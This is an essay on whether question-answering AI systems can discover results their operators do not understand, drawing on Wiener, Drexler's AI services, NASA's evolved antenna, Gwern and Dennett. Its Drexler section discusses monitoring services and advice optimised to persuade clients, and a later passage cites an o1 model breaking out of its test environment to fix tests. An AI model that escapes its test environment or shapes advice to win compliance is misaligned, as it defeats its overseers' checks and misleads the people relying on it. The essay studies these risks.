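# Can AI systems that only answer questions discover things their operators do not understand?

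## What counts as only answering, and what counts as beyond understanding

A question-answering system is an AI system that responds to questions others pose and starts no goals or topics of its own. Examples include a model that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence and a language model that returns a proof when given a mathematical problem. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and subgoals. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing set of bounded task-performing systems, as an alternative to one goal-directed superhuman agent. Whether that would be enough for science depends on whether systems that only answer can find things people could not have found for themselves. If they can, people may end up with results that nobody grasps. The philosopher Daniel Dennett connects this worry with "competence without comprehension",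 his phrase for doing something well without understanding it. By 2026, some machine-written proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step, had passed the check before people understood them.

The operator is the person or team that asks the question and receives the answer. The operator's understanding includes that of any specialists they can consult, so a result that baffles one user but makes sense to such a specialist is not beyond the operator's understanding.

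### Degrees of agency

The word "agent" still has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems. They quote differing definitions from companies that build agents: OpenAI stresses accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Some older definitions cover almost everything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions, starting with one from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that is broad enough to include a thermostat: an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade systems on four dimensions: autonomy (acting without outside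 direction), efficacy (how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Under their scheme, a game-playing program, a bare chatbot and a chatbot with tools each get a profile, so nobody has to decide whether each one counts as an agent.

Agency, then, comes in degrees. For the question of machine discovery, five arrangements matter, and they run roughly from least agency to most:

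- A fixed model maps an input to an output. Training has already set the model's internal numbers, and the question makes one pass through them. A model that scores a molecule for its chance of killing a bacterium works this way, and it has no course of action to choose between question and answer.
- A model sits inside a search loop. A conventional program generates possible continuations, such as moves in a game, the model scores them, and the program spends more effort on the promising ones. People set the rules and the goal, but nobody sets the route.
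- A reasoning model answers one prompt. It is a language model that writes out long intermediate working before its final answer. In that working it can pick a smaller claim to prove first, drop an approach and start another, so it does choose subgoals, although only in text.
- A person steers a model with tools over many turns. The model runs code or looks things up, the person reads the output and redirects it. Credit is hard to assign, because a hint in the fortieth message may contain the decisive idea.
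- Thousands of agents work together on one problem, dividing it up and passing results to each other. A person wrote the question at the top. Most of the smaller questions came from other agents.

From the outside, even the last of these can look like a system that only answers. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) counts ChatGPT on its own as non-agentic, but counts as agentic a system that takes one research query and then, by itself, searches for papers, filters them and summarises the findings. In both cases the user types one question. If a system "only answers", then, we know who set the topic but little about how much the system chose on the way to the answer. This matters because a discovery by a fixed model is good evidence that discovery does not need an agent, while a discovery by a thousand cooperating agents is hardly evidence for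 that, even if the question was short.

### What a question puts in

A question determines the topic of its answer and usually the form, but the person asking may be unable to work out the content, even when there is exactly one correct answer. For example, someone can write "What are the prime factors of this number?" in seconds, but working out the answer could take them longer than a lifetime.

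Two pioneers of computing argued over a closely related question in *Science* in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was a learning program for checkers that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

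Arthur Samuel had written a program of this kind, and he reported the same thing in his 1959 paper, with an even shorter learning time of 8 or 10 hours. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter. He did not know how much weight each feature deserved, and the program had to learn that by playing. Yet in his reply to Wiener that September, he flatly rejected the conclusion. In extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and insists that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote.

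Both men accepted that the program outplayed its author, so their disagreement was about what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from the instructions, Samuel is right, but then his point sets no limit on what people can learn from a machine, since a number's factors are "in" the number in the same sense and people still learn something by finding them. If it means that somebody already knew the result, the checkers program is a counterexample, because nobody knew the weights beforehand. Samuel seems right about goals and Wiener about content. For a question-answering system to make discoveries, both would need to be right, with people supplying the aim and the answer containing something none of them knew.

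Wiener worried mostly that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, too late to prevent harm. This worry is stronger for machines that act than for machines that answer, since people can check an answer before acting on it, if they are willing to wait. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

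### Discovery, and how to check one

An answer is a discovery when it is new, true and significant. It must be new to everyone, so a system that finds a forgotten theorem in an old journal has done something useful but has not discovered the theorem. Significance, the loosest of the three conditions, is a judgement about whether the answer changes what people can do or think next. Question-answering systems have a small advantage in meeting this condition, because somebody already wanted the answer.

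Verifying an answer means establishing that it is right. This may not require understanding how anyone found the answer or why it holds, and it can be far easier than finding the answer. The standard example is the number 2^67 − 1.

The historian Leo Corry recounts in *Hunting Prime Numbers* that the French friar Marin Mersenne stated in 1644 that 2^67 − 1 was prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not, but he did not find its factors, according to PrimePages' *193707721*. Frank Nelson Cole supplied them in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903), which he read to the American Mathematical Society that October.

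Written out, the number is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Cole first used what mathematicians knew about the form of any possible factor to sift the first sixteen million natural numbers. He found nothing. (The smaller factor turned out to lie about twelve times further along.) He then looked for two squares whose difference is the number, because x² − y² equals (x + y)(x − y), and such a pair gives both factors at once. Conditions on the remainders that x leaves on division by various small numbers cut down the candidates. One set of conditions left only values of the form 1,323,536,760n + 1,160,932,384, and further sifting picked out n = 287. Hence

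2^67 − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783² = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Checking the last product takes about a hundred single-digit multiplications and some careful adding, which a patient schoolchild can do. The child would learn nothing from the product about the sixteen million failures, the squares, or whether Cole reached the result by method or by luck.

The mathematician Eric Temple Bell later told a famous story in which Cole walked to the blackboard, multiplied the two numbers in silence and sat down to applause. In Bell's account, Cole said the work had taken him "three years of Sundays". Corry distrusts the story because Bell is the only source for the time spent and the printed paper explains the method in some detail. But the story makes sense only because the audience could be certain of the result without an explanation.

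Lucas's result could not be checked this way. According to Cole, Lucas's calculations indicated that 2^89 − 1 also had smaller factors. This was a mistake, as Corry lists 89 among the exponents that give primes. When a long calculation gives only a verdict, the verdict is only as reliable as the calculation. Anyone can check a pair of factors by multiplying them, without trusting whoever or whatever produced them, which is why the form of an answer matters so much when the source is a machine. Not every question has an answer that is this easy to check. A suggested drug has to be tested in a laboratory, and a long proof needs either patient referees or a version that software can check.

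### Out of reach, not followed, not explained

People who call a machine's answer "beyond understanding" may mean any of three properties, and an answer can have one without the others.

An answer is out of reach when the operators could not in practice have found it without the system. In 1932 the mathematician Derrick Henry Lehmer used a photoelectric sieve, a machine with rotating wheels, to find the factors of 2^93 − 1. It ran through ten million candidates in several minutes. Corry reports Lehmer's estimate that a person would need at least six minutes for each candidate, which comes to around three hundred years at ten hours a day. Yet Lehmer understood the sieve, because he had built it.

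Operators have not followed an answer if none of them has worked through its derivation. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ) used a computer to establish a property of more than a thousand configurations. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, reports the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's view that mathematicians cannot survey this proof, because no human could do the computer's part of it in a reasonable time. Mathematicians knew the plan of the proof and what the computer was testing, but they had not done the tests themselves.

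An answer is not explained when people know it is right but no operator can say why it holds. Cole's factors are unexplained in this sense. Anyone with enough patience can confirm that 193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1 and follow his whole search, yet still be unable to say why that is the smallest prime factor, and there may be no reason beyond the arithmetic.

In each sense, "not yet" is a different claim from "never". A proof may be unread so far, or too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. An explanation may be undiscovered, may not exist, or may need ideas that no human mind could hold. Operators may lack time, or they may lack some ability that no amount of time would give them. Failed attempts support "not yet", whereas "never" needs an argument about human limits or the problem itself, and such arguments are rare. Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to comprehend any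 machine they build "sooner or later", but he added that this might not happen within any given number of years or generations, so the distinction is little help to an operator who has to decide something this week.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science call part of this epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which perform too many operations too fast for any person or group to reproduce in practice. This raises the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that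 exceed their own abilities, which he calls the anthropocentric predicament.

Trained neural networks partly raise the same problem. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which is transparent enough that students in a first course often program it themselves, from the trained network, whose workings nobody can survey. Someone can therefore know exactly how a network was trained and still have little idea how it produces its outputs.

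Beisbart objects that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant. If a simulation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist can know something about all of them, so the simulation is not opaque. Nobody can know all the steps if it is divided into single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek instead call a computation opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand, which Beisbart considers too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This seems more useful for AI, because a person could in principle check every multiplication inside a small network and still not understand the answer. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the observer's limits,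 which would mean that a cleverer observer could not necessarily overcome it.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity matters little if people can check the answer. He distinguishes the context of discovery, where ideas come from, from the context of justification, where scientists test them. An opaque network can supply ideas in the first context, and scientists can test them by ordinary methods in the second. Cole's product fits this account. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that in practice the two contexts are intertwined, because scientists' judgements about when outputs are reliable enough also shape which ideas they pursue. The objection matters most where checking is difficult. Anyone can test a wild guess if the check takes an hour of multiplication, but a laboratory that can test only a hundred of the million compounds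 a model has ranked is relying on the model for all the others.

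## Drexler's case for superhuman services that are not agents

Eric Drexler bases his account of all advanced AI on a division of labour much like the one Duede draws between opaque networks and the scientists who test their ideas. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that people don't need a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world, because a growing collection of bounded services could give them every useful ability it would have. Earlier writing about superhuman AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), had concentrated on such an agent.

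### From research to services

Drexler starts from the fact that people produce AI systems through research and development, which divides into tasks such as designing a network, choosing a training method and testing the result. Software already performed some of these tasks when he wrote, and he cites programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms. He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that software cannot yet do, so on this assumption AI will come to automate them too, and the technology will improve with less and less human effort. This improvement is spread across the whole field, as it is today among loosely connected research groups, and does not require any single system to rewrite itself.

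Drexler says people value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and he calls these services. His favourite example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and geophysics to pick the right words, and it might know more than any person does. But if developers optimise it for both quality and economy, all of that knowledge will serve translation, because computation spent on anything else is waste. Drexler compares this specialisation to that of racing cars and buses, which are built for different tasks and cannot do each other's.

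Developing a new service is also a task. It involves interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building it, testing it and watching how it performs in use, and each of those jobs could be a service too. A collection of services that includes developing new ones can therefore grow to cover whatever people ask for, which was the attraction of a general-purpose agent. Drexler allows for agents as products that people may order for particular jobs, but he claims that progress does not depend on them.

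Drexler says his point about waste holds only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and training penalises both the use of resources and effects outside the task. It is not guaranteed to hold if developers reward only results.

### What operators know about an opaque service

Drexler expects deep-learning systems to stay opaque and thinks it unwise to plan on anything else. In his chapter on opaque algorithms, he argues that people can still have functional transparency, meaning they can know what a system is for, what information it has and what it can do, even if they don't know how it works.

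Much of this comes from controlling what crosses a system's boundary. A system cannot use information it never received, either in training or in use. It can infer some of what it was not given, but only so much, since nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Developers can also give a system access to a separate tool, such as a physics model. If training rewards efficiency, the system will tend not to develop its own version, so its calls to the tool will reveal when it is doing physics. Operators can monitor which other services a system uses as well. A food-production system would have ordinary reasons to use food preparation and delivery services, but a request for help synthesising neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

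This gives people who cannot follow a service a good idea of what it might be doing, but it does not tell them whether a particular answer is right. The service is still epistemically opaque to them in Humphreys's sense, and they still need a way to verify its answers. The rule about absent information, a more careful version of Samuel's claim, rules out very little in mathematics, but a service asked about a disease cannot go beyond what its data imply, however well it reasons.

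In the chapter on automating research, Drexler expects people to move from technical implementation to describing tasks in general terms and evaluating performance. In his model, therefore, operators normally do not follow the technical work.

Drexler's chapter on design and planning shows how this might work for an engineering service. A conversational layer turns a client's wishes into an informal concept, and another layer turns the concept into a technical specification, with the client revising both. The core of the service then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. The client sees the specification and the best candidates but none of the failures. Drexler wants the service to explain its proposals and report their risks. Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for a Scientist AI also makes explanation central. Drexler warns that a system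 can supply exactly what people think they want and still produce a bad outcome.

An explanation protects the client only if the system is not rewarded for persuading them. Suppose a service can offer plan A, which is worth 100 to the client but sounds so unappealing that the client has a 0.3 probability of following it, or plan B, which is worth 60 and has a 0.9 probability of being followed. If developers optimise the service for results, plan A scores 0.3 × 100 = 30 and plan B scores 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the service offers B. Making a plan sound better than it is also raises the score, because the client becomes more likely to follow it. Drexler proposes optimising advice for the results it would have if the client followed it. Plan A then scores 100 and plan B scores 60, so the service offers A, and exaggeration does not raise the score. This seems right, but Drexler adds that competition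 for customers may still favour systems whose advice is appealing and harmful.

### An antenna found by search

NASA flew an antenna designed by generate-and-test more than a decade before the report. Its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006 to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Linden, Hornby and colleagues had designed the antenna with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidate designs, keeps and varies the better ones, and repeats.

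The team's question was precise. The antenna had to weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and wide. It had to send a strong enough signal in every direction around the satellite, at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, and reflect little power back towards the transmitter. The engineers decided that it would be a wire antenna with four identical arms. The program described one arm as a series of building instructions: add a wire of a certain length, or rotate by a certain angle before adding the next. A simulator calculated how the complete antenna would behave, and the program tried to make this score as small as possible:

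F = vswr × gain error × gain outlier

Here vswr penalises reflected power, gain error penalises deviations from the desired signal pattern, and gain outlier counts the directions in which the signal falls below the minimum. SpaceNews reported that the first design took about 10 hours of computing.

While that antenna was going through its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to cover directions close to the vertical. Four identical arms cannot do this, because their symmetry leaves no signal straight up, so the engineers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which they had found hard to build accurately. Because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they replaced the outlier term with one that favoured an even signal all the way round. The program then searched for designs that fit these changes, and the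 redesign took less than a month. Tests in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that the new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, met the requirements. Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, while a pair of evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved design also took less work, about three person-months compared with five.

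According to NASA's *Evolved Antenna* (2004), most human antenna designers would never think of such a design, so in practice engineers were unlikely to find it themselves. But they could already design an antenna for the same purpose, since the contractor had produced one, and the search found a better design.

Nobody followed the search in detail either, although this matters less than it would for a proof. The engineers wrote the algorithm and could have replayed any part of it, but they would have found only a very long list of rejected wires, which gives no reason to believe that the wire that was selected is a good one.

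The physics of the antenna is well known, and the simulator can calculate the signal pattern of any wire from its shape. Whether that explains the new design depends on what someone wants from an explanation. The engineers could say in one sentence why the old design's four arms fail, and the symmetry argument covers every antenna of that kind. The calculation for the bent wire covers only that wire and gives no comparable reason for its bends, so in this sense the new design's success is unexplained.

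NASA could accept the antenna anyway because it could measure everything it had asked for. But this kind of acceptance covers only the listed requirements. The first evolved antenna met all of them, then became useless when the orbit changed and the requirements changed with it.

### Tool AI and the case for agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already used the name "tool AI" for systems that give useful answers without being agents. He raised the idea in a 2011 discussion, and by 2012 writers on the forum LessWrong were arguing about it, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superhuman AI. The essayist Gwern quotes Karnofsky's definition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. By that definition, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then takes that action, while the tool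 displays the calculation in a form the user can understand. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

This works well for routes because drivers know the roads, or can at least see where a route goes. It is harder when the user cannot judge the recommendation. Gwern cites a warning from Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people or describe it as favorably as possible. Gwern also says that users check less as they come to trust a tool more. The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan can use the tool itself, so the best plan may involve giving it more to do.

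Gwern's main argument is that systems that choose their own data, computations and actions will be more intelligent than passive ones, and that people will prefer systems that act. The first claim is technical and the second is economic, and they need separate answers.

Gwern supports the technical claim with many cases in which choice improves learning. A medical trial that examines results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Neural networks improved when designers let them concentrate computation on the most relevant parts of an input, a method called attention. Systems can also learn to select their training examples, adjust their own learning rate or decide which experiment to run next. Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can choose only to communicate, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better when other actions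 help. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile, and it may need a lot.

Drexler's report contains an answer to this, though he does not direct it at Gwern. He does not object to systems making choices internally. He describes training methods that reward curiosity and let a system plan with an internal model of its world, and he notes that such searches find unexpected solutions. But he denies that these abilities bring open-ended goals with them, however intelligent the search. A system can search very hard for a good translation or a good antenna within a fixed time and budget, and once it has delivered the result, nothing in its task gives it a reason to acquire resources or protect itself.

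Drexler and Gwern can both be right on this point, because they mean different things by agency. Gwern counts every useful choice a system makes as agency, including where it directs its attention, while Drexler is concerned with how far the system's goals extend. Drexler's services will often have a fair amount of agency in Gwern's sense. The antenna program, for example, used earlier scores to choose which candidates to try next, and would probably have done far worse if it had tried wires at random.

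A person can carry out the choices that require action outside the computer. An operator can ask which experiment to run next, run it and return the result. The system then gets the same information that an agent would have gathered, only later. A person cannot handle choices made thousands of times a second, but those choices fit inside a bounded task. The proofs that OpenAI obtained from single prompts in 2026 suggest how much such internal choices can achieve. Much of the technical claim is therefore about speed.

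Another reply to Gwern is that agents and tools specialise. On this view, most of the intelligence comes from training very large models to predict fixed collections of data, and any agent is a small addition to them. This fits early language models better than later reasoning models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning, where a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that score well.

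Gwern's economic claim is mainly about speed. If human review takes up a fraction h of a process's time, removing the human can multiply its speed by at most 1/(1 − h). In high-speed trading, where a person might account for half the delay, removing the person could double the speed, and a firm that kept its people would lose. Users also want results more than advice.

Drexler concedes part of this: he expects people to hand over control where response time decides the outcome, as in trading and missile defence. He thinks they will keep control of strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people will have time to choose among them. Most laboratory science is closer to strategy than to trading. If a test takes thirty days and human review takes one, removing the reviewer shortens the cycle by only about 3%. But if a system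 writes a proof in an hour and a referee needs a month to check it, the referee causes almost all the delay. A laboratory that dropped the referee would have no verification, so the pressure there is to automate the checking.

AI companies now build and sell agents, which supports Gwern's economic claim. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand. It also argues that training for effectiveness makes systems more driven whether or not developers intend it, and cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a real worry for systems that can act on computers, but the argument applies much less to a service that receives a molecule and returns a score.

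Drexler has revised his view because of large language models. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepts that this weakens his argument that one general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also now thinks that general agents are easier to build than he had supposed and that people will probably develop them, and he finds it worrying that a language model can readily play the part of a dangerous one. Other developments support his case, since language models acquired broad knowledge from text with little or no learning through action, and developers routinely adapt them to narrow tasks.

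In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander accepted Drexler's basic insight that the systems of 2019 were very unlike the agents Bostrom described, and that people might extend them a long way without changing their nature. But he doubted that AI could stay that way. Living things choose what to look at, what to read and whom to ask, and he wondered whether systems with that ability would at some point outperform those without it. He also suspected that agents might be easier to train than services, if the best way to produce a good general reasoner is to let it train itself in simulated worlds. He could not see why Drexler expected so little pressure to build agents when agents would be more effective.

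### Performing a task and discovering something

Drexler's argument does not establish whether services can discover things, because he assumes at the start that AI will come to automate every human task, including discovery. He gives good reasons to think that no open-ended agent is necessary if this assumption holds, but much less reason to believe the assumption. He even says that automated discovery in AI research required people to define the space of possibilities, and that defining new spaces would depend on human insight "for some time to come".

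In his review, Alexander imagines a service that has studied every past attempt to obtain paperclips and recommends plans that make production 10% more effective. Its plans cannot go far beyond what has already worked. If all services were like this, they could perform superbly but discover very little. The antenna program had a simulator that could score shapes nobody had ever built, so it did not depend on a record of past antennas and could find a good shape that designers were unlikely to try. ST5-33-142-7 is a modest discovery by the standard of new, true and significant. Its shape was new, measurement confirmed that it worked, and NASA thought it good enough to fly.

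A service can go beyond existing knowledge when it has a reliable way to score candidates that nobody has seen before. Simulators, game rules, and proof-checking software can provide such scores. When the only score is an expert's opinion, a service will tend to find what experts already like.

People still decided where the program should search. The program could not detect that the orbit had changed, and the engineers were the ones who realized they had to abandon the entire family of four-armed antennas. Drexler could reply that suggesting search spaces is another bounded task, and the ST5 case does not rule that out. Operators could score each suggested space by the best candidate found in it. This would take a few hours of computing per suggestion for antennas, but it might take decades of experiments for a new theory in physics. A service that finishes its task when it delivers an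 answer would not learn from those experiments unless people kept the question open and returned to it.

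## Dennett's warnings about tools that outthink their users

The program that designed NASA's antenna found a good shape by varying the wires and keeping the designs that scored well, without understanding what an antenna is for. Daniel Dennett thought almost all the design in nature arose in a similar way. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he built a theory of minds on this idea that covers everything from the first living things to machine learning, and his warnings about AI depend on it.

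### Competence without comprehension

Dennett took the idea from Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, quotes an 1868 critic who wrote that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly. Organisms reproduce with small variations, and those that cope better leave more descendants. After enough generations, they do some things very well without understanding them. There is a reason for a butterfly's eyespots, but no butterfly needs to know it. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of the book, explains that the reason is implicit in the creature's design but absent from its mind.

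In Turing's day, a computer was a person, typically a woman, who calculated for a living. In Living on Earth's radio interview *Minds, Machines and Evolution* (2017), Dennett says Turing realised that this work did not require comprehension. A machine with a few basic operations, and the ability to choose its next step by comparing a number with zero, could compute anything computable.

Dennett holds that comprehension is made up of many layers of competence and comes in degrees. His model is someone who leaves school after twelve years able to do things and to explain, imperfectly, what doing them involves. He compares a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona, which looks much like one. Termites build without an architect or a plan, while Gaudí had blueprints and wrote manifestos. Yet Gaudí's brain, like any human brain, consisted of some 86 billion neurons, each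 of which understood no more than a termite does. Dennett attributes the difference to cultural evolution, in which words, methods and habits, which he calls memes, pass from person to person without going through the genes. Memes gave people ways to represent reasons, question them and pass them on.

Machine learning is a partial return to design by evolution. Designers who understand a great deal now use evolutionary and similar processes to find things for them, and Dennett calls the result an age of "post-intelligent design". He told Living on Earth that people were building "oracle boxes" that answer their questions. He said we have very good reasons to believe the answers most of the time but cannot understand exactly how the boxes get them, which he found "a bit scary".

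If Dennett is right, a question-answering system needs no comprehension to discover something its operators do not understand, since natural selection produced wings without any. His theory also gives some reason to hope that people can explain such discoveries afterwards, since biologists can work out what eyespots are for by studying the finished butterfly. But selection guarantees only that a design works, and there may be no short explanation of why it works, as with the bends in the antenna's wire.

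### Handing over authority

In *The Singularity*, an essay for the website Edge, Dennett (2015) compares the idea of an AI takeover to an urban legend. He worries more that people will gradually hand control to machines that cannot think, because each step makes sense when they take it. As examples, he says that only a fool would now do a large calculation with pencil and paper, that there is little point in memorising train timetables, and that GPS tracks a driver's position better than the driver does.

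Dennett's most serious example is medicine. He argued that if a diagnostic system is better than human experts, doctors will be morally obliged to use its results, and a doctor who defies it will invite a malpractice suit. He saw no area of work that was clearly exempt, and suggested that even handmade science could become a niche pursuit, like artisanal pottery.

Each step can be sensible. Suppose a system gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right in 95% of cases and a doctor gets it right in 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of cases. The system is right in 68% of those disagreements, so a doctor with no other information should defer, despite being right in almost a third of them. If years of deferring reduce the doctor's accuracy to 70%, they disagree in 32% of cases and the system is right in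 89% of those, which gives the doctor even more reason to defer. The doctor can improve on the system only by knowing which kinds of case the system tends to get wrong.

In the last chapter of the 2017 book, Dennett described a more specific danger. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes his fear that people will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and so give them authority far beyond their competence. Dennett argued in the same book that competence does not need comprehension, but people still use signs of comprehension to predict competence. When a colleague answers a hard question well, we assume that she understands the subject, so we expect her to answer the next question too, or to admit that she can't. A system without comprehension may answer the first question well and then do neither. As evidence that people easily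 overestimate comprehension, Dennett cites ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple early chatbot, which persuaded people that they were having a serious conversation.

Dennett's warning matters little for an answer that people can easily check, such as the factors of a large number. But it would be a mistake to then assume that a system so good at factoring must also be right about a conjecture that nobody can check.

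### Losing the skill to check

Dennett accepted giving machines the drudgery of thought, provided that people did not delude themselves and maintained their own skills. He thought people were already losing skills such as map reading, and that few could still repair their own cars. In his view, a long electronic blackout would return people to nineteenth-century conditions without the skills that had made life comfortable then.

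The philosopher Alva Noë replied, in WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, that this fear is not unrealistic but that humans have always depended on technology. This seems a fair answer about cars and maps, because a driver who understands neither can still find someone who does. It is a weaker answer about a result that no specialist understands. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls reliance on such results "intellectual debt". His example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in the late nineteenth century but nobody could explain until the late twentieth. Relying on it was still worthwhile, because patients benefited for decades before researchers explained it. Zittrain worries that machine learning is adding unexplained results much faster. Researchers can explain them later only if enough of them still know how to investigate the answers and still want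 to.

### Tools that are cleverer than their users

Dennett (2019) insists that "we're making tools, not colleagues" in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, adapted from his chapter in *Possible Minds*. He wants these tools to be intelligent and accepts that they will exceed their users, so that even experts will have good reason not to trust their own judgement over a tool's. His ideal is close to a question-answering system: something like an oracle, without a conscience or a fear of death, that supplies truths with a few falsehoods mixed in.

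Dennett thinks responsibility, rather than intelligence, separates a colleague from a tool, since a tool can be cleverer than an expert. He once challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. This is difficult because a promise is credible only if whoever makes it has something to lose. Locking up a robot barely inconveniences it, and dismantling it does not kill it if someone has kept a copy of the software. Dennett therefore leaves responsibility with people, even for answers they could not have worked out themselves.

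In the same essay, Dennett takes a much lower view of what the tools could do. He calls the AI of his day parasitic on human intelligence because it extracts patterns from whatever people have produced. He says such systems do not "(yet)" have the goals, strategies or powers of self-criticism and innovation to go beyond their data by reflecting on their own thinking and goals. He gives the example of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which he considers at best a component of a mind.

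These two claims lead to different but compatible expectations about discovery. A tool that can outperform experts should sometimes return a correct answer that they could not have reached. If it cannot go beyond its data, it should find only what the data already contain, and should never detect that its operators have asked the wrong question. Both expectations can hold because data often contain things that people don't know. For example, a million measurements can imply a regularity that nobody has seen, and a system can discover it using only those measurements.

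Dennett's account of evolution also suggests that reflection (thinking about one's own thinking) matters less for novelty than the 2019 essay implies. Natural selection produces new designs without it, by generating variations that are tested in the world. Samuel's checkers program improved partly in this way, by playing games that were in no database. The word "database" fits Watson, which drew on text people had written, much better than it fits a program that can generate and score its own examples.

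Reflection seems to matter for changing the question, as NASA's engineers did when they abandoned four-armed antennas. Dennett's claim on this point was reasonable for the systems of 2019, and his "yet" left room for later ones. Reasoning models now do much of what he said was missing. They criticise their own intermediate work and abandon approaches, and mathematicians could not at first read some of the proofs they produced in 2026. But this is still not reflection on goals, since a model that drops a failed approach to a theorem keeps trying to prove the theorem it was given.

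Tools and colleagues are also hard to keep apart because scientists who receive a surprising answer want to ask why it holds, object to the reply and get a better one. Dennett says that tools are not agents because they cannot be "moved by reasons" that people present to them. But a system that handled such exchanges well could explain what its competence consists in, which is Dennett's mark of comprehension. By his standards it would be somewhat closer to being a colleague, even though it started no projects and signed no contracts.

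### Disclosure, licences and liability

Dennett wanted to discourage people from overrating their tools. In the 2017 book he proposed to "expose and ridicule" humanlike touches such as cute voices and canned jokes, and Maden quotes his view that builders of systems that deliberately hide their gaps should go to jail. Removing the appearance of a person from a language model is harder than removing a canned joke, because the model learned to write from people and its fluency is much of what makes it useful. A court would also have to distinguish gaps a company hid from gaps it never found.

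By 2019 Dennett wanted companies to publish lists of the kinds of question each system cannot responsibly answer, like the lists of side effects in drug advertisements but far longer, with heavy penalties for "overlooking" flaws. Drug companies can write their lists because they run trials. An AI developer would need a comparable programme of tests, which is feasible for a system that does one thing to one kind of input. Drexler's functional transparency would help, since people who know what information a system has received can identify some questions it lacks the information to answer. But a list based on past tests is least informative about questions unlike any that people have asked before, and discoveries often come from such questions.

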